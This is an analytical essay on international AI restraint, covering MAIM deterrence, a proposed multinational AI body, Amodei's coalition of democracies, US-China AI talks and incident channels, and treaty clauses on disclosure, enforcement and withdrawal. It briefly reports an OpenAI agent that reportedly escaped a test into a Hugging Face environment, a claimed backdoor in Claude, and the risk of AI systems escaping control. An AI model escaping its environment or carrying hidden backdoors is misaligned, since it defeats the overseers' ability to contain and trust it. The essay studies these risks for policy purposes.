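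MAIM is closer to common security, because it assumes that neither of two rivals can make itself safe by winning. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend measures to make MAIM less dangerous, such as communicating the steps of escalation clearly, building data centres far from cities, and being open about what happens inside them. Palme might have approved of all three, but he wanted rivals to remove the means of frightening each other, whereas MAIM requires each side to stay able to wreck the other's projects. Openness about the data centres would make them easier to sabotage.

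The strategy has two other parts. One is *nonproliferation*, here meaning keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, protect the files that contain the most capable models, and give companies reasons to detect and block malicious users. This complements the threats of sabotage, which work on governments with something to lose but may not deter a terrorist group that has very little. The tools resemble those of cooperative security, but their purpose is to limit what third parties can do. The United States and China could each guard their own chips without having to report on them to the other.

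The third part, competitiveness, does not restrain any state. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to secure their chip supply by making chips domestically. They reject the idea that a voluntary pause by industry could end the race. Their strategy would therefore restrain a bid for dominance but leave most AI development alone. If the United States moved chip production home, it would also become less vulnerable to the export controls that a middle-power coalition would rely on.

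### An international body beside national threats

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence keeps the threats but adds an international body, which would hold most of the computing power used for the most advanced AI in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. Every participating country could monitor the work and halt it. The body could refuse access to its chips and models. Governments could use shared off-switches and, as a last resort, intervene alone.

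The proposal adds the body because of doubts about verification. By the proposal's estimate, improving algorithms make a fixed stock of chips roughly ten times as effective every year. At that rate, 5% of the world's AI computing power, left outside the body, could do after about sixteen months what the entire stock can do today. Developers are also getting better at spreading their work over many sites, which makes it harder for inspectors to find. The proposal cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed about 40,000 people in breach of a treaty. Western intelligence badly underestimated its size until defectors revealed it.

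The paper also criticizes MAIM because two countries with equally capable AI may still race to use it. The one that automates its factories and armed forces faster could pull ahead without crossing a threshold for building AI. The body would therefore supervise how countries use advanced AI as well as how they develop it.

The proposal would go further than cooperative security, whose members report and limit their own forces but keep them, because states would hand over most of the means of building advanced AI. It takes its first decision-making rules from the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours put two war industries under a common authority in the 1950s. The Community is an encouraging example of former enemies pooling something important, but West Germany was a defeated country that regained standing by joining, and the United States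 protected all six members. An AI body would need the United States to give up control of computing power in which it has an enormous lead.

The national threats are meant to prevent the body, or whoever captured it, from becoming a tyrant. They also spare members from relying on one another's promises, because each can act alone. But they increase the risk of error. If ten countries could each shut down the facilities, and each had a 2% chance of doing so by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be about 18% a year. With thirty countries it would be about 45%. Requiring several countries to agree would reduce the risk, but members would again have to rely on one another.

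To get there, the author suggests that France, Britain, the European Union or other willing countries form an open coalition early. They would announce in advance which AI developments might lead them to intervene, but leave the exact thresholds ambiguous. Ambiguity gives a weak state some protection against having its bluff called. But it fits poorly with the predictability the middle-power researchers wanted, because a government cannot easily avoid crossing a threshold if it has to guess where it is.

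The proposal relies on both deterrence and an extended form of cooperative security. Members need the threats because they would otherwise have no way to stop the body after handing it their computing power. Without the body, the scheme would be MAIM with more participants.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would put pressure on outsiders while its members continued to build. They would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, deny it to their adversaries and gain military superiority, then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported them.

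Amodei set out the idea in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that a country facing a rival whose AI was three years ahead could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wanted democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and withhold them from adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, reject the use of AI for repression, and defend one another both with AI and against it.

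Amodei's proposal is collective defence, with allies helping each other against known outsiders. It is looser than NATO's treaty because Amodei describes sharing intelligence and jointly producing drones and cyberdefences, but not what members would have to do if one of them were attacked.

He would let less democratic countries join if they met the coalition's standards, and hoped the whole world would eventually join. Even then, the coalition would not be a collective security system, because his proposed terms don't commit members to act against a fellow member.

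Like the middle-power researchers, Amodei wants to make staying outside steadily less attractive. But a state that joined the middle-power agreement would have to stop its most dangerous work, as the other members would have done, while a state that joined Amodei's coalition could keep building under common safety rules. His pressure is therefore more about who leads in AI than about whether anyone builds it.

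### How far the democracies would slow down

His two later essays add restraint among the democracies themselves. In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. AI companies would admit independent evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He wanted to give safety work time to keep up, without halting training.

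He also set a limit on the second step. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. He argued that if the democracies slowed down by more than that, Chinese projects would overtake them, run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps become able to dominate the democracies militarily.

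This ceiling may be too low for Amodei's own purpose. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If the American lead is still about six months, as MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025, the democracies could gain only a quarter to a half of that time. To get the rest, they would have to lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down too.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed, as a third step, coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He still thought that a complete stop was neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also argued that America's advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and supported three bills in Congress to tighten control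 of chips. His company, Anthropic, had taken a similar position in May. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* held that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls had protected their advantage in computing power.

The November essay gives China a larger role than an alliance ordinarily gives its adversary. Shultz reports that Amodei also thought the United States and China could probably agree to ban the use of AI for bioterrorism, which would protect both against third parties. On the race itself, however, he treats a Chinese lead as a grave danger and an American lead as a margin of safety. A supporter of common security would expect Beijing to take the opposite view.

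Bauschard (2026) makes this objection in *The Race to What?*. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which suggested that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American projects if it thought American companies were close to success. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* likewise accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma.

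Amodei's best defence of export controls is that they lengthen American companies' lead, which by his own rule gives them more room to slow down and be cautious. The argument is sound if China would race at full speed whatever the United States did. But if China is racing partly because it fears being left behind, the controls make it harder to persuade China to slow down, and the democracies need its cooperation for any pause longer than their lead.

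*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes combining pressure with a bargain. It argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual one. This is compellence by a single state, but it aims at an agreement that restrains both. China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare-earth minerals. The threat might still get China to negotiate, but it would be less useful once a deal was signed, because a government that signed only to save its trade would have reason to resume building once it could bear the loss.

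## Talks, disclosure and confidence-building between the United States and China

Goldstein and Salib want to use trade to bring China into a negotiation over limits. The United States and China resumed official talks about AI in 2026, but so far they have mostly discussed how to exchange information and avoid accidents. Neither has publicly offered to slow down.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this gap remarkable given how fast AI was advancing. When Donald Trump visited Beijing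 in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume the talks.

US and Chinese economic officials discussed AI on 20 September, while preparing for Xi's state visit to Washington. According to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026), they talked about a channel for raising concerns about AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described that month's trade consultations as the first to include a dialogue on AI. The AI talks therefore grew out of a negotiation mostly about tariffs and investment.

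KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that Trump did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology. On 24 September he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The visit still produced an agreement. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents.

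The American announcement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, so the title does not mean that the two countries are discussing the systems MIRI wants to ban. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese government's version of the announcement, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout, though it otherwise matches the American one almost word for word.

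Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) has a summary). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that none of this commits either country to slow AI development.

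Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added, "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him as saying on the same day that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology. Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

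The most specific result came only from the American side, a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this. A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

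Bessent described the pledge in two ways that would have different effects. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule but probably not the second. An officer who approved a long list of targets in a few seconds would also count as "involved". Involvement is a weaker requirement than the promise Biden obtained in 2024, under which a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

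The pledge is the only one of these results that would limit what either country does with AI. It would limit how armed forces use AI but not what developers build, so it is not AI restraint as defined here. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention a session of the new dialogue either, although the two governments had promised one for November. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.

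### What an incident channel could do

A *confidence-building measure* is a limited step that lowers the fear of surprise, such as a hotline or advance notice of military exercises. The incident channel is one, and Berkowitz notes that some people compare it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The channel could reduce a danger that Xiao describes, in which a false warning or an unintended cyber operation by an AI system looks like a deliberate attack. A government that distrusts its rival may have little time to find out whether it is one.

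Suppose investigators trace damage to an American power grid to a Chinese AI system, and Washington thinks at first that an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Beijing would send an alert after 80% of accidents, and would send a false one as cover after 20% of attacks. If an alert arrives, the probability of an attack falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%.

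If no alert arrives, the same calculation gives an 80% chance of an attack, so silence is more alarming once a channel exists than it was before. If Beijing sent a false alert after 80% of attacks, an alert would carry no information, because it would be equally likely after an attack or an accident.

Nobody has said publicly what counts as a serious incident, so if Chinese officials thought an accident too small to report, American officials might take their silence for guilt. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

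Xiao cites a recent accident as evidence that the two countries need each other in an emergency. During a test, an agent built by OpenAI reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain the agent. The case shows that an AI accident can spread beyond the company that caused it. But anyone can download an open-source model, so the case is better evidence for making defensive tools widely available than for a line of communication between the two governments.

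### Proposals for the dialogue

Most experts who have written about the talks want them to cover more than incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), at the Brookings Institution, argue for technical exchange instead of arms control negotiations. Under their proposal, the two countries would share knowledge without either having to give up a capability.

Xiao wants a joint technical group that meets regularly and official contact points in the relevant agencies. The contact points could later develop into a fuller system for handling crises. Xiao also suggests that the two governments name types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

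Sun Chenghao, a colleague at the same centre, pays more attention to nuclear weapons. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) proposes extending the 2024 agreement on human control to Britain, France and Russia, and perhaps to other strategic weapons. It also proposes that the two countries examine each step in the use of nuclear weapons to find where AI adds risk and where they could agree on red lines. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

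Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler made the American case for military talks shortly before the Beijing summit, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They wanted specialists to work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice. The specialists would then move on to conventional weapons and discuss questions such as what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's, or if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target.

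| | What each side would disclose | To whom | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel (agreed in September)** | Serious incidents, not yet defined | The other government | None |
| **Exchange on testing (expected by Bessent)** | Methods for testing models before release | The other government | None |
| **Xiao** | Incidents, vulnerabilities and testing methods | Contact points in government, and a joint technical group | Voluntary lists of cyber activities to avoid |
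| **Sun** | Assessments of the risks AI adds to nuclear weapons | At first mainly scholars and retired officers, in unofficial talks | Human control of nuclear weapons, and red lines still to be agreed |
| **CNAS** | Views on military AI, and likely responses to particular acts | Chinese officials and officers | Human control of nuclear weapons; norms might follow |

None of these would limit how capable a model either country may train. The limits in the last column concern the use of AI, and all except human control of nuclear weapons are voluntary or still to be negotiated.

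The proposals also differ over where to begin. Stokes and Remler call military AI the most tractable subject, because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. Sun advises against rushing into substantive military talks and sees more room for discussion of civilian matters. Xiao sees the clearest early opportunity in stopping terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, and considers children's safety, jobs and education the least sensitive subjects. The CNAS authors expect talks on both misuse and social issues to be difficult. They think that distrust over COVID-19 and China's use of AI against dissidents complicates talks about misuse, and that the two political systems lead to different ideas about social disruption.

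The pledge that Bessent reported from Shenzhen somewhat supports the CNAS view, since the presidents apparently made the most progress on military AI. But they kept to principles, as Sun recommended.

### Shared danger and mutual fear

Advocates of these talks often make two arguments without distinguishing them. The first, from common security, is that each country needs the other to hold back because an AI system nobody can control would ruin both. The second, from cooperative security, is that better information would make each country less afraid of the other. Bessent made something like both arguments when he described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding.

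The arguments differ on what would happen if each government could see everything in the other's laboratories. If ignorance drove the race, the race should slow down. But if the danger is a system that nobody can control, a government that watched its rival build one would be more frightened than before, and would still need the rival to stop.

Suppose each country's most advanced project has a 10% chance of escaping control and ruining both countries, and that the two chances are independent. If both projects continue, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If only the United States stops, the probability is still 10%. Learning every detail of the Chinese project would not by itself change that figure.

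Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race would endanger even its winner depends on a danger of this kind, and Andrea Miotti takes the same view in a 2026 essay in favour of a treaty. Thomas Greminger, a diplomat who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), largely shares this view. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he argues that no responsible country wants to cause a catastrophe, and that a "shared instinct for self-preservation" may lead even strategic rivals to cooperate. He compares AI to the thinning of the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons.

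Self-preservation leads to common security only when each government accepts that it cannot remove the danger alone. A government that agrees AI could be catastrophic might instead conclude that it should be careful at home, or that it should keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Greminger himself thinks that Washington and Beijing seem most interested in keeping the most powerful models from malign actors, which they could do without limiting their own projects. The ozone comparison is a good one because a country that stops its own emissions is still harmed by everyone else's.

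Greminger endorses a *Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk*, which the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposed in its report *The Essential Convergence*. Under the compact, states would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and "collective response mechanisms". Greminger describes a light framework for managing risks and does not mention penalties, so these mechanisms seem different from collective security, despite the similar name. Members would more likely respond together to an accident or a dangerous system, much as countries do to an epidemic.

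The compact is therefore closest to cooperative security, although Greminger defends it with an argument from common security. That argument could support the compact if the minimum safeguards limited the most dangerous development. If they only required each country to test its models, both projects would continue, and the self-preservation argument would support something stronger than the compact.

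Technical exchange can also make the rival's project safer, a benefit that neither argument includes. If shared testing methods halved the danger of each project in the example to 5%, the combined danger would fall from 19% to just under 10%, about the same as if one country had stopped altogether. But the danger could go back up if the developers became more confident and moved faster or attempted more dangerous systems.

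### Disclosure and secrets

Any useful alert gives away some information. If one country warned the other that an unreleased model had attacked a foreign network by mistake, the recipient would learn that the model exists and roughly what it can do. Xiao also proposes notices about vulnerabilities, which carry a further risk because the recipient might exploit a flaw before the sender had repaired it.

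Vulnerabilities in AI models have already caused trouble between the two countries. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A private warning to the developer might have been easier to believe than a public accusation, but only if the developer did not suspect the sender of looking for weaknesses to exploit.

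Some information is much less sensitive than the rest. A government can explain how it tests whether a model helps people make biological weapons without revealing how its own models scored. It can report the time and place of an accident without explaining how the model works. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, between proving compliance and exposing secrets, is therefore milder for alerts than for inspections. But the sender decides what to include, so the recipient cannot tell whether an alert is complete.

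By contrast, Sun expects the two sides to find mutual transparency about nuclear command systems difficult for some time, and so wants much of the early work done in unofficial meetings. Xiao warns that even unofficial meetings are getting harder to hold, and asks for them to take place online or in third countries, where researchers can take part without fear of losing a visa or damaging their institution.

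Much of the relevant knowledge also belongs to companies. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because firms and universities understand the most advanced systems while governments have the power to handle a crisis. Bessent could promise to share good practice in testing, but American companies would have to supply much of it, and those companies regard Chinese developers as competitors who may already have copied from them.

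### Talks without limits

Both governments could carry out everything they announced in September and still build superintelligence as fast as they can, because nothing they have agreed to gives them a reason to stop.

The lack of limits also makes the disclosure less useful. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, a count of 19,000 tanks was reassuring because it was below an alliance's limit. The United States and China have no agreed ceiling on AI to compare a report against. If Beijing told Washington that a new Chinese model had passed its safety tests, American officials would learn little beyond the model's existence.

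Such news has already made relations worse. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, people in Silicon Valley were shocked at how close it came to the best American systems. According to Xiao, the release intensified a debate in Washington over whether Chinese firms had copied abilities from American models, and Bessent later raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. More information about a rival reduces fear when it shows that the rival is holding back, but this release showed that China was catching up.

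Supporters of the talks can reply that small steps lead to larger ones. Xiao expects contact points to develop into a proper crisis system, and Stokes and Remler think an exchange of views could eventually produce norms and standards. The record so far is not encouraging. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, but in May 2026 the CNAS paper was still calling for experts to discuss what such control would mean in practice.

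Stokes and Remler recommend military talks partly because these would promote responsible behaviour without constraining American capabilities. They also want American diplomats to use the talks to explain how the United States would respond to particular Chinese actions, which could strengthen deterrence. Talks used this way may well prevent a war that neither side wants. But they rely on clear threats as much as on reassurance, so they should not be counted as common security just because two rivals are talking.

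The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* offers a more direct route from talks to restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down but not for an agreement to do so. Having the means first could help, because a government has little reason to negotiate a slowdown that it could neither carry out nor check. The signatories also have the expertise that Xiao thinks governments lack.

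The letter's request alone is compatible with several ideas of security. Two rivals could use tools for pacing to hold back together, members of a larger group could use them to show one another that they were keeping to a limit, and a coalition might demand that an outsider adopt them. The letter belongs with the talks because both would prepare for restraint without yet requiring any.

### Two understandings of trust

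PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) says in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem. Bessent took this view of China after Shenzhen, when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which people were using in cyberattacks. Like Amodei, he treated an American lead as protection, whereas common security requires each country to see its own progress as part of the danger.

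The experts also disagree about what would make the other side trustworthy. Stokes and Remler think trust depends on a record of keeping promises. They consider China's record poor, citing a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, and conclude that the United States should be vigilant. Xiao puts more weight on the political relationship. Progress in official talks will probably require at least some mutual confidence, and governments can help by not imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

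In November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent insisted that competition over AI had nothing to do with the pledge on military decisions. The presidents still met, but the restrictions may have made Chinese officials less willing to discuss details, though nobody outside the talks can be sure.

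Each approach to trust has a weakness. A government that waits for a good record may wait a long time if the two countries have few agreements to keep. If it waits for a better atmosphere instead, any quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan can interrupt work on AI. Palme's rule against linkage addresses this second problem, and the talks are exposed to it because they began inside a trade negotiation whose truce expires in January 2027. An incident channel in particular has to work when relations are at their worst, because an accident is then most likely to be mistaken for an attack.

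## Whether the parts of a mixed proposal fit together

An incident channel would work badly if Washington had also promised to punish every accident Beijing reported. A single treaty could contain both provisions, so after identifying the idea behind each clause, a reader still has to check whether any clause makes another harder to carry out.

### Limits that weaken enforcement

After the Cold War, many people hoped that Europe could have both collective security and deep cuts in arms. Richard Betts (1992), in *Systems for Peace or Causes of War?*, argued that each can undermine the other. Collective security needs members with enough spare forces to overwhelm an aggressor together, whereas arms control usually cuts forces towards a balance in which neither side can overwhelm the other.

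Mearsheimer mentions the same tension in a footnote to *False Promise of International Institutions*. He writes that supporters of collective security usually want widespread arms cuts but accept that members need considerable offensive strength to challenge an aggressor. He cites the political scientist Charles Glaser for the view that this might make the system less stable.

The problem is worse when the balance is between two powers. Suppose ten states have 10 units of military strength each. Nine of them can bring 90 units against an aggressor's 10, and the ratio stays the same if all ten halve their forces. If there are only two states, with 50 units each, neither can bring superior force against the other. Betts's objection is therefore strongest against limits that aim at parity between two great powers or two blocs, as the CFE treaty did.

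The kind of forces matters as well as the number. According to SIPRI, the CFE treaty was meant to remove the ability to invade a country, seize territory and hold it against a counter-attack. If every state kept only forces suited to defending its own land, they might be unable to help another state that was attacked. The aggressor would be weaker too, but if it still managed to seize territory, nobody could easily take it back.

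A reader can spot this conflict by looking for an enforcement clause that depends on a capability another clause takes away. One solution is to exempt an international force from the limits, as the Brookings consortium suggested. Esade's *Institutions for a new generation* also proposes an international peace force and, contrary to Betts, argues that a collective guarantee would allow disarmament to advance. That could be true if the force existed before members cut their own forces. But the United Nations has never received the forces its Charter provided for, so members would be unwise to disarm on the promise of a future force.

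AI restraint mostly avoids this conflict, because a limit on training leaves members with their warships and trade. The conflict would return if members needed advanced AI to sabotage a holdout's project, or to catch up with one that had pulled ahead. Scher and his colleagues considered banning the chips themselves, after which a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed to break the agreement. But members would need just as long to respond in kind. The draft instead keeps the chips under inspection, which lets members resume work quickly but also lets a country cheat more quickly.

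Limits and military aims can coexist. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time, and Jervis quotes Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's view that arms control can be compatible with military policy. These are good reasons not to reject a treaty just because it is mixed, but a reader still has to check what it leaves for enforcement.

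### Blame that weakens reassurance

Reassurance works best when governments admit mistakes, but a government that expects punishment has reason to hide them. Suppose a Chinese company accidentally exceeds a training limit and Beijing finds out first. If Beijing reports the breach, it loses 2 points through sanctions. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that others will discover the breach and impose a penalty of 5 points, an expected loss of 1.5. Beijing therefore stays silent, and would report the breach only if the penalty for doing so were below 1.5 points.

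*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains clauses that can work against each other. Under Article IV, a government that discovers a run above the limits must halt and report it. Article IX requires each government to set up a secure way to report restricted discoveries that researchers make by accident. But under Article II, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A government might hesitate to report a company's mistake if the report would label the company a threat to humanity. Exempting breaches from this presumption when a government promptly reports and stops them would remove most of the conflict.

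Never blaming anyone also has drawbacks. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a critical history of American arms control, Dodge (2026) faults Washington for hesitating to call out violations in case this harms the process. Governments that see a breach go unchallenged may conclude that breaches have few consequences. But an accusation can also drive a state out of an agreement. North Korea cited a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, along with American hostility, when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026).

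The conflict is most likely where the same body hears confidential explanations and decides on penalties. A treaty can separate the two jobs by having inspectors report only what they found and a different body decide later whether the breach was deliberate. This should work for accidents and disputes over what a rule means. It won't help much with a government that broke the limit on purpose, but then there is little reassurance left to protect.

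### Disclosure that identifies targets

Under MIRI's draft, each government would submit a register of its large chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The technical body could also require a country to move its chips to fewer sites. According to the notes, consolidated assets are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", so the register would also serve as a list of targets.

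This conflict can arise wherever the states that receive the locations may also use force against the sites. How serious it is depends on what those states already know. Scher and his colleagues think intelligence agencies probably know where the large data centres are, so the register would mainly reveal smaller ones. They cite the START I treaty of 1991, under which Washington and Moscow exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. The precedent is encouraging, but the exchange did not reveal where submarines were at sea, so each side could still retaliate after a surprise attack. The United States and China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack on their data centres, but a country without nuclear weapons would take a greater risk by disclosing its sites.

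One fix is a promise not to attack any site that is open to inspectors and follows the rules. Suppose a government thinks an undeclared site has a 50% chance of being discovered, and that a rival that discovers it will attack 40% of the time. The government then puts the chance of an attack at 20%. It will expect declaring the site to make it safer only if it thinks a declared site's risk is below 20%, so the promise has to be believable.

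Another solution is to disclose less. MIRI's draft allows inspection methods to vary by site, and its notes suggest less intrusive methods for military and intelligence data centres. This would protect some secrets, but according to the notes, other parties might find it unfair. The sites that a rival suspects most would also be inspected least thoroughly.

### Councils that cannot punish their strongest members

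A reader can test a governing body by imagining each leading member accused in turn and checking whose consent the others would need to punish it. The UN Security Council cannot punish a permanent member, because that member can veto the decision. The National Interest describes how two superpowers with vetoes paralysed the Council during the Cold War.

On MIRI's two-member council, the accused government could block an inspection and overrule the technical body. The two governments also fund the regular budget. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten a training limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it.

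Changing the voting rules would not be enough, because a powerful member can use the threat of leaving much as it would use a veto. The League of Nations had some success with weaker states in the 1920s. Mearsheimer notes that it settled a dispute between Finland and Sweden over the Åland Islands, and that its pressure got Greek, Italian and Yugoslav troops out of Albania. But when France occupied the Ruhr, a German industrial region, in 1923, it refused to let the League consider the matter and threatened to leave if the League intervened.

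Esade proposes to restrict the veto. This could work when the other members are stronger than the accused and willing to act, but it would not create a coalition able to punish the United States. A consequence that needs no vote would be more practical. If inspectors reported a breach and the violator did not correct it by a fixed date, the treaty could release the other parties from the same limit. This threat is believable because a government that feared falling behind would probably want to exceed the limit too. It would deter a state that values mutual restraint, but if that state broke the limit anyway, the race would resume.

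MIRI's draft partly avoids the problem by letting the United States and China act without the council's permission, so the two countries would depend less on the council and more on deterrence.

### When a party leaves

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in July 2026, is about how an agreement to cap training compute should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, that some less capable states have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, a country's main reason to comply is that a violation would damage its reputation.

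None of the earlier treaties in Finke's survey sets out conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Most of their provisions deal with a state that wants to leave before then.

| Treaty | How a party could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty (1922)** | After about 14 years, with two years' notice and no reason required | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone in 1936 |
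| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)** | By giving notice and citing extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it, and left in 2003; many members do not recognise this |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)** | By giving notice and citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| **New START (2010)** | With three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty has since expired |

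Under common security, each rival holds back because the other does, so if one leaves the agreement, the other has to be released from it as well. The naval treaty worked this way. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, shows that a bargain between two rivals can also fail because of third parties. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue" states. A holdout that came close to superintelligence could end a bargain between Washington and Beijing in the same way.

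Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so that signatories would have time to respond before an outsider overtook them. Four months is less suitable for a signatory that already has large data centres, because it could start training on the day the notice expired, and its rival would have had only four months' warning. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, which gives the rival more warning but could keep both governments bound by the limit while an outsider built a data centre. A treaty could let the United States and China suspend the limit together at short notice, but require much longer notice from either if it left alone.

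Collective security has more difficulty with exit, since a state planning aggression has the most reason to leave. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and Finke would also leave one out of an AI agreement if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally cannot withdraw from a treaty without a withdrawal clause unless they all consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. This would not stop a great power from leaving, but it would give the others legal grounds to treat it as still bound. Finke bases the recommendation partly on the relative success of the naval treaty. That treaty allowed exit after 14 years, so it is better evidence for a long minimum term than for barring withdrawal.

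A cooperative security agreement rests on consent, so it has to let states leave. It can still require a departing state to give its reasons and to keep admitting inspectors until its notice period ends.

### When the danger passes

A treaty also needs a way to end, or to loosen its limits, once developers can build advanced AI safely. Finke calls a test for raising the limit a *relaxation condition*. Under the paper's plan, the agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

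Letting the limits expire after five years unless they are extended favours whoever wants to build. A government that expected to win a race could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. Keeping the limits until everyone agrees to lift them would instead favour whoever gained from the freeze. But if superintelligence could be catastrophic, it is less dangerous to freeze development by mistake than to race by mistake.

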